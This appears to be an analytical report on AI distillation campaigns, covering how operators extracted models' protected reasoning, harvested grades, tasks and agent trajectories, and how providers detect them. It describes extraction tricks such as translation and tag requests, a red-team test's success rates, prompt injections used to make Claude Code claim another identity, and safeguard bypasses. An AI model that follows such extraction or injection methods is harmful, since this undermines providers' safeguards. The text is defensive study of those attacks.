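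Google Threat Intelligence Group also didn't name the sender. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and says it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the internal reasoning. This would have been difficult if detection had required all 100,000 prompts, so the systems probably recognised either individual requests or a pattern in the first few. Google also mentions defences that can make a student model perform worse, but doesn't say whether it used them here.

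### OpenAI's July campaign

Two companies have accused Moonshot of trying to obtain their models' hidden reasoning. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had moved to a more targeted approach late in its campaign and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of being responsible for part of a campaign against OpenAI's models.

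OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines protected reasoning as the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The campaign's operators manipulated the model into reproducing this record where they could read it. OpenAI says they didn't break its encryption, get into a database or directly access other users' stored conversations.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. The activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

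The count could have risen by 11,000 users in three days without that many new users joining, because an investigator who has found one set of extraction prompts can find more users by searching earlier traffic for related ones.

At its peak, the campaign averaged four prompts per user over two days, too few for any sensible volume limit to stop. The content of the prompts was more distinctive. Many people use the words "reasoning trace" for ordinary reasons, but very few would need a model to reproduce the protected record of its reasoning. A provider can therefore give more weight to a single request for that record than to the phrases that set off the 2024 warnings.

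Still, if a trick spread on social media and thousands of people tried it for fun, they might also send about four prompts each. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so people with other motives were looking for it that summer. To rule out this explanation, OpenAI would need to show that the accounts shared an operator, or that the reasoning they requested was for questions from a training set.

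OpenAI says the campaign was coordinated but that it isn't clear whether all the activity was related. It attributes only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and it published no technical evidence for that attribution. CyberScoop asked for more information, but OpenAI declined, citing security.

The numbers are far smaller than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's reports. But Zhang and colleagues needed only 10,000 examples of full reasoning to raise their student models' scores substantially, so 16,000 prompts could have been valuable if most of them had worked. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

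OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. It said other companies' models had the same weakness. It also shared information with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

In October, Anthropic described defences that include a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) that looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to 许, it works in two stages and runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.

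Anthropic had used a two-stage design before, in a system that blocks other kinds of harmful requests. An earlier version of that system more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but required 50 percent more computation. To reduce this overhead, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a design in which a small classifier screens every exchange and a larger, more accurate one checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. A flag from the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first classifier can be tuned to be oversensitive.

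Suppose the first stage flags 5 percent of innocent requests, and the second wrongly confirms 1 percent of those. The share of innocent requests that the system blocks is then

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

Two stages together catch slightly fewer extraction attempts than either would alone, because both must flag an attempt. If the first stage catches 98 percent of attempts and the second catches 95 percent of those that reach it, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. But the expensive model has to read only about one innocent request in 20. These figures are invented, but they show how a provider can get a low rate of false alarms from two fairly ordinary detectors.

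Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 percent, close to the rate for its safeguards against biological weapons. It hasn't published the share of extraction attempts that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is difficult to judge without that number, because a detector that never flagged anything would have no false positives.

The requests the classifier has blocked include ones that told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language and ones that told it to write its reasoning inside particular tags. These are more precise targets than a phrase. Translation requests are common, but the first kind is suspicious because the text to be translated is reasoning that Anthropic has withheld. A simple comparison of wording would miss a translated copy, so it makes sense to catch the request before Claude answers it.

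Tags are harder to interpret. Alibaba's pipeline used them to collect Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic's 2024 prompting guide advised developers to have Claude think inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Plenty of software written then is probably still running. A classifier has to distinguish an old prompt that asks for visible reasoning from a new one that tries to extract the protected reasoning, and the two can look very similar.

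Mistakes are therefore likely to fall on a particular group of customers. If one innocent request in 100 mentions reasoning, and all the false alarms occur among those requests, an overall rate of 0.1 percent becomes 10 percent for that group. The bank that has to explain its decisions could have a much worse experience than the average suggests. (What such a rate means across all of a provider's traffic depends on the base rate, the share of cases that really are distillation.)

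Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Before then, a distiller could keep trying new wordings without paying for the blocked attempts.

This helps somewhat to separate curious users from people collecting data, because one failed attempt costs a curious user very little. It doesn't help testers such as Figueroa, who may have to try hundreds of prompts to find a flaw. Customers whose innocent requests are blocked also pay for the mistake.

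### A 90 to 99 percent reduction

Anthropic says "early evidence" suggests its new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, states more exactly that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

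Anthropic has to recognise distillers before it can count what they extract. If a campaign finds a method the company doesn't know about, the classifier won't block it and the count won't include it. The figure should be more reliable for distillers that Anthropic had already identified by other means, such as payment details or network addresses, because the company could then see how much less they extracted.

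According to 日本時事新聞, the figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform. Customers can buy access to Claude through cloud companies as well, and Anthropic said in February that distillers spread their traffic across both.

The whole reduction can't be attributed to the classifier, either. Anthropic introduced the classifier alongside restrictions on how customers' software can handle Claude's reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The company hasn't said how much each measure contributed.

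Even a 99 percent reduction can leave a lot of data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and one percent of that is about 1.5 million. The OpenThoughts dataset has 114,000 examples. The 1.5 million figure is an upper limit, because most of Alibaba's exchanges may not have contained full reasoning, but the largest campaigns started with far more exchanges than they needed to train a student model.

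Anthropic says that its defences have cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers were paying customers whose requests it now refuses. The refused traffic amounts to trillions of tokens. Anthropic argues that this gives companies a financial incentive to do nothing about distillation. The lost revenue also gives Anthropic a reason not to exaggerate how many customers are distillers, which makes its account somewhat more credible.

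### Rules that apply to every developer

Some of the new defences restrict how a model's reasoning can be reused, whatever the prompt is for. For a model to continue an earlier line of thought, the provider has to save the reasoning or let the customer's software send back a protected copy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict where that copy can be used.

For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic restricts how API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

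In GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation in which it was generated. If the customer's software changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after that message. OpenAI has also stopped older, less protected models from processing what newer ones generated.

A program can check these rules exactly, because they depend only on whether the earlier messages have changed, not on why. But there are often good reasons to change earlier messages. Suppose the airline's support assistant has exchanged 40 messages with a passenger, and the airline's software replaces the first 30 with a short summary to save money. Under OpenAI's rule, the model loses its later reasoning and has to work through the problem again. The airline pays for more tokens, the passenger waits longer, and the answer may be worse.

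日本時事新聞 lists trimmed tool results and changed settings as other common edits with the same effect. OpenAI advises developers to change the history only by adding to the end. To shorten a conversation, developers can use OpenAI's compression feature, which keeps later reasoning intact. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers have had to update their software.

None of these developers count toward a false positive rate, because no classifier has flagged them. A provider could report a rate of zero for a rule like this even if the rule disrupted thousands of legitimate applications.

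### From 54.0 to 0.2 percent

In November, OpenAI published the results of an internal test of its defences, in which six AI models tried to make OpenAI's models reveal protected reasoning. The attacking models could see only what an outside customer would see, and they changed their approach according to the responses. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it had at its release in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. 日本時事新聞 reports the average success rates.

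| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first column shows that attacks on GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning worked more than half the time in this test, even though OpenAI had disrupted the July campaign more than a month before the model came out.

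Several defences contributed to the improvement. OpenAI used past successful attacks to train the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what customers send, and another checks what the model produces, including tool calls, because the customer's software receives those as well as the answers. If the airline's assistant looks up a booking, for example, the second classifier checks the text that the model passes to the booking system.

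Reasoning from earlier requests used to be easier to extract than reasoning from the current request. Now it is harder, probably because the API can discard earlier reasoning when something about the conversation has changed. The model needs its current reasoning to answer the question, so OpenAI has to rely on training and classifiers to protect it.

The two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the test can't show which one caused the difference. OpenAI has started to apply some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra but hasn't published a result for that combination, which would help separate the two effects.

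OpenAI also didn't publish a false positive rate, which is a more important omission. A model that refused every prompt containing the word "explain" might do very well against the six attackers, but it would also refuse legitimate requests from users such as maths teachers. Anthropic gave a false positive rate without a detection rate, and OpenAI did roughly the opposite, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' classifiers.

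An average success rate can also hide a method that works reliably. If 499 attacks fail and one succeeds, the rate is only 0.2 percent, but a distiller would reuse the successful attack with thousands of different questions until OpenAI noticed. The damage would depend on how long that took, which this test doesn't measure. OpenAI recommends that other developers record every successful attack and try it again whenever they update their defences.

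That is why OpenAI has a second layer, which looks for links between requests and accounts and then bans whole groups of accounts. OpenAI says it now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but this number is hard to interpret without knowing how many belonged to distillers and how many of their users soon opened new ones.

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and should be able to see them. Willison made much the same complaint two years earlier. OpenAI still shows a summary, and its test doesn't cover distillers who rebuild approximate reasoning from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues, who did this, suggest that defences that examine whole batches of requests could work better.

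Anthropic warns that distillers will switch to less protected models unless other developers adopt similar defences. Zhipu had already made this switch for its cybersecurity tasks. If a campaign to collect reasoning did the same, Anthropic would record a drop in extraction even though the student model might lose very little.

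## Requests to grade answers, write tasks and demonstrate agent work

Safeguards for a model's hidden reasoning do not protect its visible answers, such as scores, new exercises and repaired programs. A collector can train on these without seeing the reasoning behind them.

### How scores become rewards

A grading request contains a question, at least one candidate answer and usually a rubric, and asks for a score. Reinforcement learning needs such scores in subjects like medicine, where a short program can't check the answer.

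Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, weighted by importance. In one version of their method, the reward for an answer is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a rubric grades answers to the question of why antibiotics won't cure a cold. It gives a weight of 1.0 to stating that viruses cause colds, 1.0 to stating that antibiotics only work on bacteria, 0.7 to explaining when to see a doctor, and 0.3 to suggesting rest. The student model writes four drafts, and the teacher grades each one against the rubric.

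| Draft | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four | 1.00 | +1.35 |
| B | Viruses, bacteria, rest | 0.77 | +0.41 |
| C | Viruses, doctor | 0.57 | −0.41 |
| D | Viruses | 0.33 | −1.35 |

The last column comes from GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and that Gunjal and colleagues also used. It subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.67, from each draft's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here 0.25. Training then makes drafts like A and B more likely and drafts like C and D less likely. GRPO needs more than one draft because it compares drafts with each other.

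Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 drafts per question. Their medical dataset has about 20,000 questions, so one pass through it means grading about 320,000 drafts. Checking each criterion in a separate request would take between 2.2 and 6.4 million requests. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10 gave better results in their tests and needs only one request per draft.

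In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on 3,500 medical conversations. Fine-tuning on expert answers led to a score of 20.4 percent on a test of medical advice. Using a judge model's grades as rewards led to higher scores, 23.9 percent without a rubric and 35.9 percent with rubrics. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main test results, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

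### From UltraFeedback to DeepSeek

Researchers were collecting grades from stronger models well before this. In October 2023, Ganqu Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed the instruction, and explained its scores. Hugging Face used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and trained its Zephyr model to prefer the better ones.

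Prometheus, which Seungone Kim and colleagues introduced the same month, is a 13-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers. GPT-4 supplied all its training data, including 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 answers with feedback. On a test with 45 rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with those of human graders, about the same as GPT-4's. A collector who copies a teacher's grading this way can stop sending grading requests once the copy is good enough.

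The Prometheus recipe also required GPT-4 to write five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. Such requests are unusual because few customers want low-scoring answers, although someone who trains exam markers might.

Rubrics have since become a common source of rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers used rubrics first to evaluate models and then to train them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies rubric-based rewards to agents.

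DeepSeek's use of Claude as a reward model, which Anthropic reported in February, is the clearest known case of this. The campaign totaled just over 150,000 exchanges, some of them for other purposes. Even if every exchange had graded one draft, at 16 drafts per question they would have covered only about 9,400 questions. That is enough for a useful experiment or for training a grader like Prometheus, but small for a company of DeepSeek's size.

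### What grading for training looks like

Anthropic hasn't published any of DeepSeek's grading prompts, so a provider has to infer what to look for from how this kind of training works.

The same question should appear many times with different drafts, because GRPO compares a group of drafts for each question. The rubric should change with every question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one list of generic criteria for all questions, and it did worse because it missed what each question required. An airline that checks its support assistant would more likely use one rubric for all answers, with criteria such as politeness and correct baggage rules.

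The drafts themselves may look odd, because a student model in training produces answers that no company would send to a customer, including some that stop mid-sentence at a length limit. They may also contain another model's name or reasoning tags. The average score should rise gradually over days or weeks, because a training run grades each batch of drafts and adjusts the student before producing the next. An airline's scores, in contrast, would mostly change when it releases a new version of its assistant.

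A request for a score with no explanation is also a weak sign of distillation. The reward is only a number and the provider charges for every extra word, whereas the airline's staff would want to know why a reply failed. But developers who are distilling may want explanations too, because graders can be more accurate when they explain themselves first, and explanations help developers find mistakes in their data. GPT-4's very negative written comments were the only reason staff at the data company Argilla noticed that about 2,000 poor answers in UltraFeedback had the top score.

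Each of these features also appears in innocent traffic. A company may generate several drafts of a reply, have a model grade them and send the customer the best one. An airline whose assistant runs on a Qwen model would submit drafts that read like another model's. HealthBench, the public test that Gunjal and colleagues used, contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with a rubric that doctors wrote for it. OpenAI's grading script for the test checks each criterion separately, so one run takes around 50,000 requests, and three runs would match DeepSeek's February total.

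A provider can recognise HealthBench's rubrics because they are public. It can also check whether a customer sends one draft per question or several, and whether the drafts keep changing, because a test run usually ends after one answer to each question. But a small company that trains its own support model with Claude's grades would look the same as a distiller, and under rules like OpenAI's the legal difference would depend on whether its model competes with the provider's.

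NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. If a provider quietly makes its answers worse, a collector who grades them regularly should notice the drop. The collector might use the same provider's model for this grading. The provider would then receive its own earlier answers back with a rubric attached.

### Tasks with checkable answers

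A request for a training task may start from a document, a piece of code or just a subject. The response contains a problem, a solution and ideally a test that a program can run. For example, a model could write an exercise about planning a van's route, a function that solves it and ten sample routes with the correct travel times. In reinforcement learning, the test supplies the reward without further output from the teacher model.

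The number of tasks needed is large because tasks wear out. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail has no above-average members, so the student learns nothing from it. If the student solves a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

Reinforcement learning methods that compare a student model's attempts at the same task need some attempts to succeed and others to fail. With 16 attempts, a mix is almost certain if the student's success rate is 50 percent, but the chance is only 15 percent if the rate is 1 percent or 99 percent. As the student improves, it solves its old tasks almost every time, so the developer needs harder ones. Anthropic says that distillers use its models to generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that reinforcement learning requires.

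These requests may therefore continue throughout a training run and get harder over time. The prompts might define difficulty by how often a model fails, rather than by age or exam level as a school would.

Software tasks are easier to make from code that already works. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-smith, a method that breaks working programs in ways that make their existing tests fail. The task is to repair the program, and the tests show whether the repair worked. Simple scripts created some bugs, and a language model told to damage or rewrite a function created others. The method produced 50,000 tasks from 128 public code projects.

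A request to insert a subtle bug into working code can come from a software company as well as from someone writing training tasks for a model. In mutation testing, developers deliberately add faults to their own code to see whether their tests catch them. Their requests would involve one company's programs, while a task writer's would cover dozens of unrelated public projects.

Exam writing is the innocent use that most resembles task writing in general. Teachers and publishers also want new problems with answers, but most of them need text that a person can read, such as marks for each part or a solution that explains the method. Websites where programmers practise for job interviews are harder to distinguish from distillation, because they need the same package of problem, solution and automatic tests. But LeetCode, one of the largest, has only a few thousand problems, since no human learner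 could work through 50,000. A company that orders that many probably doesn't intend them for human learners, unless it writes tests for many schools or employers.

Requests for tests alone tell a provider almost nothing. Programmers ask for tests of their own code all day.

### Rewriting politically sensitive questions

Most requests for training data show what a student model lacks, but one group of DeepSeek's requests also showed how the company wanted its model to behave. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude generate "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek likely did this to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

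Anthropic doesn't show an example, so it's unclear whether Claude rewrote the questions, the answers or both. A developer could pair a safe answer with the original question and use it directly for supervised fine-tuning. A rewritten question could be used to teach the student which nearby subject to move to. If the developer had both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, they could also train the student to prefer the safe one, much as Hugging Face did with UltraFeedback's scores.

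Chinese companies need data of this kind whether or not they distil anything. Rules that took effect in 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, companies should test their models on a bank of forbidden questions, and the models should refuse at least 95 percent of the time. The models should also refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set of acceptable questions on subjects such as politics and history, so a model that refused everything political would fail. Examples that avoid answering a forbidden question but still discuss its subject are therefore valuable, and a capable foreign model can write them quickly.

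Requests for approved replies about Chinese party leaders are unusually specific. Coding exercises could help almost any language model, but a set of these replies is useful only for a model that will operate under Chinese rules. A provider that finds such a set learns something about the student model's intended market, even if it knows nothing about the accounts.

But other customers could have reasons to send similar prompts. A foreign company that wants to offer a chatbot in China has to follow the same rules. Academics who study censorship might collect sensitive questions and evasive answers to train a program that detects evasion. A school or a toy company might want its assistant to politely avoid all political topics, although it would be unlikely to limit its list to Chinese dissidents.

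### Zhipu and the security challenges

Zhipu's campaign combined task writing with grading and split the work between two American companies. Anthropic says in its September report that Zhipu's researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag challenges before the release of the company's GLM-5.3 model. Solving such a challenge means finding a secret piece of text, called the flag, in a vulnerable system. These challenges suit reinforcement learning because a script can check the flag.

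As described earlier, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its safeguards. It had another US company's model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu employees choose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

A script can check whether a solution found the right flag, but a model can find it by luck. Zhipu might have wanted grades to learn whether each solution was a good example to train on. Chen and colleagues call a flawed argument that reaches the right answer "spurious reasoning" and describe rubrics that score each step to catch it. Anthropic doesn't say what Zhipu's rubrics contained.

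Neither provider saw the whole operation. The other company would have seen a customer solving many security challenges, as students and professional testers do, while Anthropic would have seen a customer grading someone else's solutions. Because grading requests include the candidate answers, Anthropic's traffic contained text that Zhipu had taken from the other company's model. A provider that notices another model's output in grading requests can warn the company that runs that model.

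Anthropic doesn't name the other company. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, but that figure may come from a different campaign.

Anthropic says that Zhipu sent reasoning it had already captured from Claude back through Claude to clean it up for training its GLM models. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through this cleaning process. It attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period and says that most of them were for cleaning distilled outputs. Most of the requests in one of the largest published campaigns therefore didn't collect new answers.

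Cleaning requests might be fairly easy to recognise because they contain text that the provider's own model wrote. A provider that keeps its model's outputs could compare incoming prompts with those outputs, using the same MinHash method that finds template families. Ordinary users also paste a model's answers into new conversations, but they rarely paste its reasoning, which most of them never see.

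In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the finished model can build a complete working attack by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly for its cyber skills among open-weight models, which anyone can download. These results don't show how much distillation contributed to the model. Zhipu also had its own researchers and data, and Anthropic hasn't published a test that separates their contribution from that of the collected answers.

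A government evaluator could easily produce traffic like Zhipu's, because testing a new model's cyber skills also involves building challenges from known vulnerabilities, running them on several companies' models and grading the results. But the evaluator would usually ask for far fewer solutions and have an agreement with the provider.

### Recording an agent's steps

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a travel-time calculator that ignores rest stops. The software sends the request to the model with definitions of its tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs tests. When the model calls the tool that opens a file, the software runs it and sends back the contents with all the earlier messages. The model then calls tools to edit the code and run the tests, and this continues until the tests pass. Anyone who saves these messages has an agent trajectory.

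The developer of a student model can use that record for supervised fine-tuning. The loss described in the first section is usually computed only on the tokens the teacher wrote. It leaves out file contents and test results because the student has to learn what to do next, not how to invent test results. As a precaution, developers often discard jobs in which the tests still failed at the end.

Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 5,016 successful trajectories, most of them from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student solved 40.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for an open model at the time, so a few thousand good records can improve a student substantially.

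Each step an agent takes is an exchange, so one job can produce many exchanges. If an average job takes 30 steps, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February would amount to about 430,000 jobs, still some 86 times as many as Yang and colleagues used.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax's targets included orchestration (coordinating several tools or agents on one job), and Moonshot's included computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A computer-use trajectory consists largely of screenshots. A provider that could compare the screenshots might find that thousands of jobs start from the same desktop, with the same files in the same places.

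Repeated starting points are probably the best sign in prompt content that someone is collecting trajectories. After a real developer's agent fixes the travel-time calculator, the next request begins from the repaired code. A collector resets the project to its broken state and tries again, either to get a successful record or to collect several different ones, so a provider would see the same bug in the same files eight or sixteen times. The provider might also see tool results that are too neat because another model made them up in place of a real booking system or test program.

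Xiaomi started from its own users' coding sessions. A saved session shows which files an agent opened and the test results, but nobody can rerun it. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the environments, presumably so that a student model could attempt the same tasks with working tools. Anthropic says that Xiaomi also had Claude write both the developer's request and the reply in a conversation, and judge the quality of some answers.

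The campaign used more than 1,500 accounts, each averaging about 13 requests a day. A single agent job can easily take more requests than that, so that rate is not unusual. But a request to rebuild a project's files from a log is rare in ordinary programming, because the developer already has the files.

Most of the replayed traffic began just as Xiaomi's free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The timing is also consistent with Xiaomi deciding to use the logs only after it had collected them.

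### MiniMax and Claude Code

NSA, CISA and FBI also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to develop its own software, and used prompt injections to try to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to override its other instructions.

The advisory doesn't quote the text or explain why MiniMax did this. One possible reason is that a model trained on thousands of trajectories containing the sentence "I'm Claude" may introduce itself as Claude to paying customers. Changing Claude's stated identity before collecting the trajectories would avoid having to edit them afterwards. MiniMax might also have wanted to show Claude's work to users under its own name, as Anthropic says Moonshot did with Kimi, but the advisory doesn't accuse MiniMax of that.

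Companies commonly give a model a new name. An airline may want its assistant to speak for the airline, and many companies prefer customers not to know whose model they rent. Naming it after a competing model or that model's developer is much less common, and a provider can easily search system prompts for such names. The search would also find some innocent cases. Many coding programs let users switch between models, and a system prompt written for one model can remain after the switch. People who compare chatbots also paste in prompts from all of them.

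### Ordinary coding agents

Coding is among the most common things people pay Claude to do, so most agent trajectories a provider sees come from customers who only want working software. Until recently, these customers were easy to recognise because a developer would interrupt, change the plan or complain about the result. But many companies now run large numbers of agents overnight unattended, and their logs contain as few human remarks as those of someone collecting data for distillation.

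Saving complete records of agent work is not suspicious. Companies keep them to find out why an agent deleted a file, for example, or because an auditor requires it. The provider can't see whether records are saved anyway, because this happens on the customer's side.

Resetting a project to the same starting point is a better sign, but companies that make coding agents do that too. Before releasing a new version, they run it on a fixed set of bugs, often several times each, to check for improvement. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so running it eight times produces 4,000 trajectories from repeated starting points, nearly as many as Yang and colleagues used for training. But as with other benchmarks, the test set stays roughly the same size, while a collector's supply of projects should keep growing.

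None of these signs would reveal data collection from genuine users. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the shell company's purpose was to collect the exchanges. Developers who use such a service work on their own projects, fix each bug once and complain about interface details such as buttons.

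Sometimes coding requests reveal a distillation campaign. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning. Many engineers write similar programs for a legitimate purpose, to distil their own company's models. The code usually names the teacher model it queries, which can help distinguish the two cases.

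## Combining the signals and judging the error rate

Nearly every sign of distillation in prompts also appears in traffic from innocent customers. Several weak signs in the same set of prompts can still be strong evidence if innocent customers' prompts rarely show them together.

### Adding up weak evidence

The usual way to combine such signs is with likelihood ratios. A feature's likelihood ratio is the share of distillation campaigns that show it divided by the share of innocent customers that do. If 70 percent of campaigns and 35 percent of innocent bulk customers send mostly templated prompts, the ratio is 2, so finding a template doubles the odds of distillation. The ratios of independent features multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each feature a score:

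log(odds after) = log(odds before) + Σ log [P(feature | distillation) / P(feature | innocent)]

The example below uses a group of linked accounts that sent 20,000 prompts in a month. Its percentages are invented because no provider has published real ones.

| What the provider finds | Campaigns | Innocent bulk customers | Ratio | Score (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most prompts share a template | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | +0.30 |
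| Prompts cover subjects evenly | 40% | 4% | 10.0 | +1.00 |
| Most prompts request written-out reasoning | 60% | 6% | 10.0 | +1.00 |
| Few or no grading requests | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | −0.07 |

The scores add up to 2.23, which multiplies the odds by about 168. The lack of grading requests barely matters, because most campaigns in this example don't send many either.

The effect of a factor of 168 depends on the odds beforehand. If one group in 10,000 is a campaign, the chance that this group is one rises to only about 1 in 60. If payment records had already narrowed the search to a pool where one group in ten was a campaign, the same prompts would raise the chance to 95 percent.

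### A good detector and a rare offence

The same arithmetic applies to a detector that simply flags accounts. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is harvesting answers for distillation, and a detector catches 90 percent of harvesters and flags 0.1 percent of innocent accounts. A second, independent signal catches 80 percent and flags 1 percent, respectively. For a provider with a million accounts, the numbers are as follows.

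| | Harvesting accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Flagged by both | 72 | about 10 | 88% |

The first detector flags only one in 1,000 innocent accounts, but there are so many innocent accounts that they make up 92 percent of those flagged. Requiring both signals removes nearly all of these mistakes, but it misses 28 harvesters instead of ten.

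Nobody outside the providers knows the true base rate. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, assumes that 0.01 to 5 percent of transactions and at most a few percent of accounts on a typical platform are malicious. These figures cover every kind of abuse, so the share for distillation would be smaller. If 1 account in 100 were harvesting, about 90 percent of the flags from the first detector alone would be correct. The same detector could be almost useless at a company with a much lower base rate.

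### When one cause produces several signals

The jump to 88 percent depends on the two signals being independent. An innocent account flagged by the first detector must be no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged by the second.

This assumption fails for evaluation firms. A firm that compares models for banks might use one prompt template, cover dozens of subjects, request written-out reasoning so that its staff can see where a model went wrong, and have another model grade the answers. All four features follow from the firm's business, so once the provider has found three of them, the fourth adds little evidence of distillation. A company that sells labelled text also uses the same instruction with varied material and may want a reason with each label.

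Suppose 60 percent of the 1,000 innocent accounts that the first detector flagged also set off the second. Then 600 innocent accounts remain alongside the 72 harvesters, and only 11 percent of the accounts flagged by both are harvesters. For accounts the first detector has already flagged, the second signal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, rather than the apparent 80.

A provider can avoid this mistake by comparing a suspected campaign with the innocent customers whose traffic looks most like a campaign's. In the first example, covering subjects evenly and mostly requesting reasoning together multiplied the odds of a campaign by 100. If 30 percent of evaluation firms cover subjects evenly and 50 percent mostly request reasoning, the same two features multiply the odds of a campaign rather than an evaluation firm by only 1.6.

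Khilar shows that no improvement to the detector can get around a perfect innocent double. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some innocent group sends prompts that follow exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's. A test that catches the campaign with probability β must also flag that group with probability β, so its false alarm rate is at least πβ. If the provider wants a false alarm rate no higher than α, then

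β ≤ α / π

Suppose that in one out of every ten weeks of legitimate traffic, the prompts look the same as those of a distillation campaign. A test that relies on prompts alone would flag those weeks as often as it flags the campaign. If false alarms are limited to 1 percent of legitimate weeks, the test can therefore catch at most 10 percent of such campaigns.

### Errors per request, per account and per cluster

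A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per request or per customer. Anthropic reports a rate of less than 0.1 percent per request for its extraction classifier. If each request had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, a customer who sent 1,000 innocent requests would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. Acting only after five flags would reduce the chance of wrongly acting against that customer to 0.4 percent.

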